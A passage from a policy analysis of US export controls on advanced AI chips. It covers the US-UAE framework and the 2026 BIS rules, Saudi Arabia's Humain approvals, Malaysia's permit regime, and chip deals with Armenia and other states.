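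Another compromise would leave ownership unchanged and let American officials see how the chips are used. Helberg said in February that G42 had agreed to build such a monitoring system. In April, the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" one, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

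### Keeping hostile owners out

Barring hostile owners restricts the host much less than requiring American ones. The host can still choose local, American, French or Japanese investors, as long as certain others cannot gain control.

A data center company can promise not to issue shares to a Chinese investor, but it usually can't stop its parent from selling its stake to one. The state can prevent such a sale if its law requires investors to report large purchases and lets officials block or reverse them. The statement reported by Bloomberg Law also says that American and Emirati officials will deepen their exchanges on how to screen such investments.

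Deciding who counts as hostile is the difficult part. A law that copied the American list of embargoed countries would force the UAE to treat China, a major trading partner, as an enemy. A more neutral law would bar control by any state that has not accepted the same security duties for its own data centers, and by companies based in such a state. It would also need to cover board seats, vetoes and operating contracts. Otherwise, an investor could stay below the shareholding limit and still run the data center.

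Many states could accept such a rule on equal terms. The United States already screens foreign investment, and the UAE has its own reasons to keep Iranian owners out of its data centers.

The American ownership rule would be hard to apply reciprocally. In October 2025 MGX and its partners, including a BlackRock infrastructure business, agreed to buy Aligned, a Texas company with 50 data center sites, for about $40 billion. If the UAE could demand in return that Emiratis own most of every American data center, Amazon would have to sell control of its sites in Virginia. Limiting majority ownership rights to countries that supply the technology would not help much, because Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes essential machines for producing them. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could not each own 51 percent of the same company.

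## The agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates

The agreement between the United States and the UAE is further along than any other of its kind. The two governments announced it in May 2025, the first chips arrived about a year later, and in July 2026 BIS wrote part of it into American law. But most of what the UAE promised appears only in press releases, officials' remarks and news reports.

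### The framework of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the launch in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The text that the governments released, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), runs to fewer than 200 words and contains four commitments:

- The United States will "facilitate" closer cooperation on technology, including a 1-gigawatt (GW) AI data center, the first part of a planned 5 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi.
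- The project will meet "robust US security standards", which the text does not name.
- The two governments will make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States.
- They will set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and assess progress.

The text gives no number of chips, no sum of money, no penalty for a breach and no end date.

A longer version of the agreement almost certainly exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) refers to investment commitments "in the framework", including a commitment to match investments with spending on American AI infrastructure, but the published text contains no such commitments.

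According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus on ten square miles and run it with American companies. Its computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud data centers). The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and agreed to work with the United States on know-your-customer checks. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the White House said the UAE would also "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, and would bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States.

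Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year, starting in 2025. Reuters also reported that a draft of the agreement gave a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The governments did not confirm either figure. According to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*, the official statements also did not specify which chips the campus would use.

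The reported total fits the size of the campus. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (The National, 2025). That is two kilowatts per chip. At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would fill the campus in five years.

Five hundred thousand chips a year is also far more than the AI Diffusion Framework's country cap would have allowed. A B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, so 500,000 of them come to 18 billion TPP, about 23 times the basic cap for a middle-tier country through 2027. The difference is smaller for G42 alone, whose reported share is 3.6 billion TPP a year. As a national validated end user, it could have bought 5.06 billion through 2027. The larger change was for American companies, which under the Framework could have placed no more than 7 percent of their computing power in the UAE.

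### From the announcement to the first chips

Chip shipments did not start in 2025 as Reuters' sources had expected. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had put the deal on hold because they feared chips would reach China. In October it reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to settle its investments in the United States first. The United States therefore seems to have held back approvals over both security and money, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

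American companies got their licenses before G42 did. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had licensed it in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE. It had already accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 there under licenses from the Biden administration. The new chips were GB300s. An A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992, so the license covered roughly 5,000 to 7,500 GB300s, depending on whether the conversion uses the GB300's four-bit or eight-bit speed.

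Later that November, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, on condition that the company meet security and reporting requirements. That is about a third of G42's reported yearly share. At Heim's figure of two kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts (MW), or slightly more because the GB300 draws more power than the B200. That many chips would be enough for a serious AI business but too few to use even the first 200 MW of the campus's capacity.

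The working group also moved slowly, at least in public. It was due to be set up by the middle of June 2025, but the clearest sign of its work is a meeting on March 26, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government, the State Department said afterwards that the UAE would keep its access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The department did not say who would have to demonstrate compliance or to what standard. The National (2026) reported that the UAE reaffirmed its pledge at the same meeting to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. This sum is more than twice the UAE's annual economic output.

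In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and that more were on the way. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which repeats his announcement, doesn't give the number of chips in the batch or name the recipients.

### How much of the campus exists

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected date in late October. Apparently, none of Stargate UAE was running by then. The first 200 MW will be 4 percent of the planned campus's capacity.

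The embassy gives a higher figure, 500 MW in 2026, which may include other buildings on the campus. But Ambassador Al Otaiba had earlier given a figure of 200 MW, two weeks after the launch, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). The lower figure is safer to use until someone reports a working data center.

The other 4 GW may never be built on a single site. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans because of the war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran's armed forces had released a video in April that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The first phase will probably go ahead at the current site, with more protection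 against air attack, while the rest becomes a network of data centers around the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, as well as sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned and that it reviews the details continuously.

Spreading the servers out helps protect them from missiles, but it makes the chips harder to guard and count. American officials would have to check many sites instead of one, and the UAE might be reluctant to let them into a military data center inside a mountain. The published framework describes a single cluster in Abu Dhabi and gives American officials no right to enter any site.

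Electricity supply could also slow the project. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

### The rule of July 10, 2026

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the July rule did not give the whole country free access to AI chips, although news coverage often described it that way. The mistake is understandable because BIS included two provisions in the rule that work in opposite directions.

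BIS first moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes close allies such as Japan and South Korea. At the time, the license requirement for advanced chips applied in practice to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. This change alone would have let companies across the UAE buy the chips without a license, except for those with a Chinese parent.

BIS then kept the license requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted only the buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Latham & Watkins wrote that the upgrade in country group "does not by itself free up AI chip exports". The exemption applies only if the company that ultimately receives the chips and all the end users are on the list. Banks and shipping companies that take part in the sale don't have to be listed.

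| Buyer in the UAE | License needed for advanced chips? | Can it use the STA exception for other sensitive goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Yes |
| State-owned corporations and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | Yes |
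| All other companies | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them |

STA, or Strategic Trade Authorization, is a license exception that covers certain military goods, satellites and goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters who use it must notify the recipient, collect a written statement and keep records. These conditions do not apply to the chips, because BIS removed the license requirement itself for buyers on the list. A listed American company may therefore face more paperwork to import thermal cameras under STA to guard its data center than to import the chips.

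The approval also covers American companies more fully than Emirati ones. It includes every subsidiary of the eight American companies, but for G42 the list names only the holding company and one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. An exporter selling to another part of the group should therefore ask BIS first.

A company that isn't on the list can still apply for a license for each order, or it can ask BIS to add it to the list. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, along with the company's ability to follow the rules and its record of doing so. As with G42's renewal, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, and BIS has another five to inform the company. That is quick, but BIS has published no security standard that would guarantee an applicant's approval.

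The rule does not cap the number of chips a listed buyer may receive. G42 needed an approval for 35,000 chips in November 2025, but since July 2026 American export law has not limited the size of its orders. The two governments may still be observing the limit of 500,000 chips a year that Reuters reported, but if so, the limit is part of an unpublished understanding. BIS also does not say in the rule whether the security conditions from November still apply to chips that G42 bought under that approval. New orders don't require a license, so BIS cannot attach license conditions to them.

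Everyone on the list remains subject to the end-use controls in Part 744 of the EAR, which restrict exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods and who else will use them. These include BIS's November 2026 restriction on remote access. If Core42, Microsoft or an Emirati ministry wants to supply a Chinese company with the computing power of more than 200 GB300s, someone in the transaction needs a license, even though it needed none to import the chips.

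The November rule also raises the question of whether the most powerful chips still need a license for export to the UAE. In July, BIS based that requirement on the worldwide license requirement in section 742.6 of the EAR, which it has since removed. For the less powerful controlled chips, the section named the UAE. BIS presumably added the UAE by name for the most powerful chips in November, since it would be odd to control only the weaker ones, but an exporter with an unlisted customer in Dubai would need to check the current wording to be sure.

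The rule has little effect on ordinary trade. BIS expected it to spare exporters about 50 license applications a year, saving them 25 hours of work and $950 in total. Its value comes from a few very large orders and from letting companies plan without waiting for permission.

### What each side gave and received

| Item | Given by | Where the public can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a 1 GW data center, as part of a 5 GW cluster | United States | Text of the framework |
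| 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | United States | News reports |
| Approval for G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s | United States | Commerce Department statement |
| Country Group A:5 and license-free chips for listed buyers | United States | Federal Register |
| Easier investment in the United States | United States | Text of the framework |
| American data centers at least as large as those in the UAE | UAE | White House statement; BIS press release |
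| $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States | UAE | Statements by both governments |
| Measures against diversion, and KYC checks | UAE | Commerce Department press release, without details |
| An end to AI ties with China | UAE | News reports |

The most valuable US concession is set out in a regulation, but the UAE's promises are known mostly from descriptions by officials and journalists, some of which are vague. The White House said the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" data centers, so a loan or the purchase of an existing data center could count. The phrase "as large and as powerful" might refer to money, electricity or chips. If the later phases cost as much per gigawatt as Stargate UAE, matching the whole campus would cost about $150 billion.

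The UAE got several benefits that have little to do with data centers. Once it left Group D:4, Americans could support its military drone programs without the earlier restrictions. The UAE may also find it easier to buy American companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States makes some foreign buyers of sensitive technology companies file for review in advance, but Morgan Lewis notes that buyers eligible for STA may be exempt. For now, this exemption would help the UAE government but not G42 or Core42. It would partly fulfill the framework's promise of easier investment.

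#### The reasons BIS gave

BIS gave mainly military and commercial reasons for the upgrade. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India shared. The UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran, and had worked with the United States against Iran and its allies for decades. It is also America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and a large investor in the United States. BIS also mentioned technology security, calling the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. But it described the Emirati controls as covering military, chemical, biological, missile and nuclear goods and "other sensitive items", without saying whether those items include AI chips.

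If the UAE earned its status mainly as a military partner, the United States may be slow to withdraw it over a security lapse at a data center, especially during a war. The UAE could also lose that status over a political quarrel, even if every chip is where it should be.

The UAE, a new member of country group A:5, is the only country in the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5. The four regimes are the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their members agree on which goods to control, and they share information, including about exports they have refused.

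A member of an export control regime has at least committed to other governments that it accepts a common list of goods, though membership does not prove that its controls work. Russia belongs to three of the four regimes and China to one, and BIS gives neither country favorable treatment for it. For the UAE, the United States is relying on Emirati law and on promises made only to Washington. BIS in effect accepted a bilateral commitment in place of membership, without publishing it.

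### The case against the bargain

Critics worry first that the chips will be diverted. In May 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, warned that chip deals with Gulf states, made before any new chip rule was in place, gave the Chinese Communist Party an opening. The UAE is a major global transit point for goods, and BIS acknowledges in the July rule that illicit procurement networks could exploit both the country's logistics network and its favorable status.

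David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to such worries that the chips arrive in racks about eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so an inspector can simply count them. Counting should work well at Stargate UAE, where the finished racks will stand in one guarded place. It would work less well across a network of sites, some of them underground, and it cannot show who is using the chips remotely.

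The exemption for the UAE's armed forces deserves at least as much attention as G42's past dealings with Huawei, the best-known link to China. The Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024. Under the July rule, the armed forces can import the same chips as Microsoft, with no license, expiry date or American operator. This goes well beyond the campus Lutnick was describing in 2025, when he defended the framework by saying that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services.

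The reported promise to cut AI ties with China is also hard to interpret. Alibaba's cloud division opened its second data center in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the framework. So the promise presumably covers G42 and its partners, or the equipment in the new data centers, and does not exclude Chinese AI companies from the country. No one without the text can tell whether Alibaba's expansion is a breach.

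Another objection is that the bargain moves computing power out of the United States. Heim called the campus larger than any other major AI infrastructure project announced by then. While advanced chips are scarce, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is unavailable to American buyers. The matching promise is meant to address this, and BIS says the rule will not compromise construction in the United States. But Emirati money does not increase the supply of chips in the short run. If American data centers would have found other investors anyway, the UAE's investment replaces theirs, and the campus still leaves the United States with less computing capacity. The promise helps more where American projects lack capital or need power plants that Emirati money can fund.

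The severity of this loss depends on who controls the chips abroad. Computing power that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi is still largely under American control, although the UAE could seize it and Iran could bomb it. The United States has much less control over computing power that G42 or an Emirati ministry owns. The reported four-to-one split in favor of American companies would therefore be one of the most important terms of the agreement, but it is not in the July rule.

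All of these disputes are harder to settle because no investment schedule or list of laws is public. Outsiders can't check whether the UAE has paid for the data centers it promised or changed the laws it said it would change.

### The case for it

Supporters mostly argue that the agreement would extend American influence. David Scott, the chief strategy and safety officer of MGX, says that a country wins the AI race by spreading its technology until everyone depends on it, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whom the embassy quotes, expects Gulf data centers built on American technology to spread faster than China's in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, and American companies could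 serve those people from there with little delay.

Many of these supporters have something to gain. MGX needs American licenses, and Brett McGurk, a former White House official also quoted on the embassy's page, advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE. Their argument may still be right. A ministry in Kenya that builds its services on American models in an Abu Dhabi data center will find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones later. The United States also gains influence over the UAE, which has planned its investments around American chips and needs a new generation of them every few years. Al Otaiba says his country is "not hedging". If that is true, Washington could badly hurt the UAE by stopping the next delivery, but it could do very little about the chips already there.

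Excluding Chinese suppliers achieves little while Huawei is short of chips, but Huawei might have enough by the time the last phase of the campus opens. The agreement would then have kept a rich customer from funding Huawei's growth and from becoming an example Huawei could show other buyers.

Revenue is the most certain benefit to the United States. Stargate UAE alone costs $30 billion, and Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco will receive much of that. But while demand for chips exceeds supply, these companies could sell many of the same chips elsewhere, so only part of this revenue is additional. That part would grow if supply caught up with demand. McGurk also doubts that the United States can win the AI race without partners that have spare capital and energy.

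The influence argument is stronger for letting American companies build in the UAE than for allowing license-free chips for the Emirati armed forces or an unlimited supply for G42. The United States could have gotten most of the benefits by issuing licenses with set quantities and published conditions. That would have been slower for G42 and the UAE, and the administration evidently wanted to be generous after the war with Iran.

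Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become the template for other Gulf states and strategic partners. The rule combines an upgrade in country group with a list of approved buyers, and BIS can easily copy this form.

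## Saudi Arabia and other host states

Saudi Arabia is the obvious next candidate for an agreement like the UAE's. It announced its AI plans in the same week as the UAE, and its state-backed AI company received approval for the same number of chips on the same day as its Emirati counterpart. But the UAE has since moved to Country Group A:5 and Saudi Arabia has not. Terms differ even more among other host states. Malaysia introduced its own permit rule for AI chips and then faced a new US license requirement. Armenia, whose economy is a small fraction of the size of Saudi Arabia's, has reportedly secured more chips than the Saudi company's published approval allows.

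### Humain and the US-Saudi agreements

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the AI company Humain on May 12, 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, backs the company, which develops data centers, an Arabic language model and office software, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). During Trump's visit, Nvidia said it would sell Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. AMD announced a $10 billion project with Humain, and Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. Nvidia and AMD still needed permission from BIS to export the chips.

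The permission took six months. On November 18, 2025, the crown prince visited the White House and the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The White House called it a memorandum of understanding, which governments normally use when they do not want to create legal duties. According to the White House summary, the kingdom would gain access to American AI systems while the United States protected its technology from foreign influence. The summary did not specify a number of chips or a security standard. The crown prince also raised his investment promise to almost $1 trillion, roughly four-fifths of the kingdom's annual economic output.

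A day later, the Commerce Department authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which Reuters valued at about $1 billion. At 60,000 TPP each, they total 2.1 billion TPP. This exceeds what Saudi Arabia's cap would have been under the AI Diffusion Framework, even if that cap had been doubled, but is less than half of what one national validated end user could have bought.

On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval covered about 6 percent of that number. At the price Reuters used, the full order would cost about $17 billion. It would require many more BIS decisions, and the United States could change the terms at each one.

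### What Saudi Arabia and Humain promised

The Commerce Department made Humain's approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not publish the requirements. Withholding them is normal for a license, because US law generally keeps license applications and related information confidential, but it is less satisfactory when the license carries out an agreement between governments.

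The Saudi state seems to have made promises too. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that, according to a draft chip rule Commerce later withdrew, the administration had already required government assurances from Saudi Arabia. The assurances are unpublished and could range from a general promise to prevent diversion to a right for American officials to enter Humain's buildings.

The best-known promise comes from Humain, whose chief executive, Tareq Amin, has reportedly said that the company will not buy Huawei equipment. If Humain keeps this promise, American officials have less reason to worry about Chinese hardware in its data centers. But the promise covers only Humain, and Huawei has operated its own cloud data centers in Riyadh since 2023. There is no public evidence that the kingdom agreed to close them.

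No published term requires Humain to become an American company or to sell shares to Americans. Humain is preparing a public offering, but Arab News reports that it has set no definite date or size. American investors might buy some of the shares, but the Public Investment Fund would keep control if Humain sold only a minority stake.

### Saudi Arabia's position in late 2026

By the end of August 2026, systems with chips from the American company AMD, the MI355X, were already serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. In October Humain and Nvidia announced another 84 megawatts of computing capacity with around 27,000 chips. Hancock (2026) writes in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the work would start in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployments from the middle of 2027.

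The October plan might fit within the November 2025 approval, depending on the chips. The approval is for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, so 27,000 newer chips would exceed it if each counted as more than about 1.3 GB300s. Humain may also have used part of the approval already, or received another that is not public.

An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts of AI computing that Humain plans, or about 60 percent, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Such an arrangement should reassure Washington about who uses most of the computing power, even though a Saudi company supplies it.

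Humain and Elon Musk's American company xAI plan a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. At the October plan's ratio of about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, it would hold roughly 160,000 chips, more than four times the number in Humain's published approval.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personal ties to Gulf leaders, so his resignation in November 2026 added some uncertainty. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its contracts while focusing more on compliance and on checking how customers use its chips. Hancock thinks Gulf governments' more immediate worry is that the turmoil could slow Washington's export approvals.

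### Why Saudi Arabia is not in Country Group A:5

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the list of country groups, places Saudi Arabia in Group B and in D:3 and D:4, the chemical-biological and missile groups. The UAE left D:3 and D:4 in July 2026. BIS has not published a reason for upgrading the UAE but not Saudi Arabia.

Ata notes in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE was the first Arab state to enter Country Group A:5, so Saudi Arabia is outside the group, like Qatar, Kuwait and the other Gulf monarchies. BIS explained the UAE's inclusion mainly by its military partnership with the United States and its role in the war with Iran. Membership in the multilateral export control regimes cannot explain the difference, since neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE belongs to any of the four.

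Saudi Arabia's suspected missile production is another plausible reason. CNN reported in 2021 that US intelligence agencies believed the country was making ballistic missiles with Chinese help. If officials still believe this, they would have trouble removing Saudi Arabia from the missile group, however well Humain guards its chips. Country groups cover many kinds of goods, so a dispute about missiles can also delay chip exports to a data center.

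Staying in D:4 has these effects:

- **Chips.** Humain, Saudi ministries and American companies building in the kingdom all need licenses.
- **Other sensitive goods.** Saudi buyers cannot use the part of the STA license exception open to A:5 countries.
- **Missiles and drones.** Exporters and American citizens still face restrictions on supporting Saudi missile and drone programs. Before its upgrade, the UAE could not even receive an American military drone temporarily for a trade show without a license if the drone fell under missile controls, according to the Federal Register.

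The United States has more legal control over Humain's next order than over G42's. If Humain fails an inspection, BIS can refuse the next license or attach stricter conditions to it. To do the same to G42, BIS would first have to remove the company from the approved list or let G42's approval lapse in April 2027. The need for further licenses exposes Humain to delay and uncertainty, and its lenders cannot be sure that the chips will arrive.

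Saudi Arabia could get relief without being placed in A:5. As of July 2026, BIS was not enforcing the chip requirement against D:4 countries that were also in A:6, a less favorable group that includes Israel. BIS could also keep Saudi Arabia's country group unchanged and add Humain to an approved list, which would lift the chip requirement for the company without easing the missile controls.

### Malaysia's permit rule

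Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021 and had approved 117 projects by November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Much of the growth is in Johor, next to Singapore. Unlike the Gulf states, Malaysia wants foreign companies to provide most of the investment.

In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. On July 14, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, effective immediately (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025).

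The directive behind the announcement is narrower. It rests on a section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act that covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that someone may use them for weapons of mass destruction. The procedure has three steps:

1. An exporter with such knowledge or suspicion notifies the ministry at least 30 days before moving the chips.
2. The ministry decides whether to allow the movement.
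3. If it does, the exporter applies for a permit.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons link does not have to notify anyone. A trader sending H100s to a Chinese shopping site could therefore argue that the rule does not apply, even though the shipment would break American law. The law firm leaves open whether the ministry will demand notice in every case. The directive is broader than the announcement in one respect, though, since it covers advanced chips from any country.

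Malaysia's list of chips largely follows the American one, and an application for a permit must include a reexport license from the originating country, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Malaysia thus relies partly on BIS's judgment. "Originating country" is ambiguous for a chip that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made, but the ministry presumably means the United States.

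An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of RM10 million, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million, or about $5 million. At the price Reuters used for the Gulf approvals, $5 million would buy roughly 175 GB300s. The prison term might deter the managers of a company moving thousands of chips, even if the fine does not.

#### Trade commitments and the US response

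Malaysia made broader promises in a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025. Yin (2025) writes in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* that the agreement commits Malaysia to mirror US restrictions aimed at "shared threats", align its export controls and invest $70 billion in the United States. The investment, equal to about a sixth of Malaysia's annual economic output, is an unusual promise for a country trying to attract capital.

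The Malaysian government reads its obligations more loosely. In a Q&A about the agreement, the trade ministry, MITI, says the article on economic security does not require Malaysia to follow American sanctions. The ministry says Malaysia would act under its own law and on its own timetable, after discussions with Washington. So if BIS blacklisted a data center customer, American officials might expect Malaysia to act within days, while Malaysia could say it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

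In November 2026 BIS nonetheless added Malaysia to its list of countries at risk of diversion, amid an investigation into entities linked to the Singaporean company Megaspeed. The prospect of controls had already made lenders wary. Three days before BIS released the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited banking executives who said about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled. Investment had been strong earlier in the year, with Malaysia drawing RM123.5 billion (around $30 billion) in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

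Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply with the American rules. On December 1 he admitted that officials were struggling to enforce them because they did not know who was importing the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He had asked Washington for a list of the importers.

The request is reasonable, because American authorities receive license applications and exporters' reports that Malaysia cannot see. But Malaysia could also collect much of the information itself. Its 2025 directive covers chips leaving or passing through the country but does not create a register of chips entering it. The trade agreement, as published by The American Presidency Project, requires Malaysia to support technology for full pre-arrival customs processing. Officials could use such a system to record the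 importer, destination and serial number of every AI server before it arrives.

On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia could accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had told Trump this in Manila. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no such condition on Malaysian-made chips. Accepting the condition may do little to get Malaysia off the list, also because American officials would not learn from it who rents computing power in Johor.

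Malaysia has some leverage to refuse conditions, since American companies rely on its factories to package and test chips. But it can't easily give up the relationship. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry, and Google alone has a $15 billion project there.

### Armenia, Kazakhstan and India

Armenia looks like a poor candidate for a large shipment of advanced chips. It has about three million people, and its buyers need licenses because it is in Country Group D:1. It also belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with fewer checks than at an ordinary border.

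The United States has also approved chip exports to Armenia. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors in August 2025, when Trump hosted the leaders of Armenia and Azerbaijan for peace talks at the White House. Firebird, an American company building a data center in Armenia with the Armenian government's support, announced its first export approval that November. During Vice President JD Vance's visit in February 2026, Firebird announced a $4 billion expansion to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and said the expansion had export approval. The figures come from Firebird, and the license conditions are not public.

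Armenia gained access to advanced AI chips without making a large investment in the United States. It probably helped that the data center had an American operator and that Trump wanted a diplomatic agreement to succeed. The location still carries a risk because the operator can guard its building but cannot change Armenia's customs arrangements with Russia.

Kazakhstan is also in D:1 and the customs union. In November 2025 it announced a plan to buy up to $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, around the time it agreed to join the Abraham Accords, Trump's program for normalizing relations with Israel. Unlike the UAE, Kazakhstan belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet it remains in Group D.

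India got its status more conventionally, by joining three of the four multilateral export control regimes between 2016 and 2018, after which BIS moved it to Country Group A:5. Better export controls may not have been the only reason for the upgrade. The United States had named India a Major Defense Partner in 2016, and BIS cited that status when it made the change. Because India is in A:5, an Indian-owned data center generally needs no license for advanced chips under the November 2026 rule, so India can bargain over trade and investment without first asking for permission to import the hardware. In February 2026, India and the United States said they would increase trade in data center goods, including AI chips.

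### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to organize AI exports through programs open to many countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, including chips, cloud services, AI models, applications and security measures. The government can help selected groups with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees.

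The program makes American technology easier to buy, but taking part does not replace an export license. The order requires every package to comply with US export controls and places the main duties on the companies. Accepting a subsidized package does not commit a host government to pass a customs law or admit inspectors.

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, in December 2025. The governments that sign it say they will cooperate on everything from minerals to chips and data centers, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026, and India in February.

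The declaration is a political statement that does not legally bind its members. It sets no chip quotas and provides no inspectors or procedure for handling a breach. Signing it does not give a government a particular export status. The UAE moved to Country Group A:5 six months after signing, while Qatar is still marked in two columns of Country Group D. Singapore signed at the start, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security named it as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

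The administration has considered a stricter common system, in a draft rule with worldwide license requirements. In March 2026 the Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalize the approach of its Middle East agreements, in which Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to invest in the United States. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Alper and Nellis that the draft rule could help prevent diversion. But he thought the license requirements were too broad and raised concerns that Washington wanted leverage over allies more than security.

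### Comparing the terms

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia | Armenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips allowed | No published limit for listed buyers; news reports of 500,000 a year | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain | No published cap; licenses for buyers without an American parent | About 50,000, according to Firebird |
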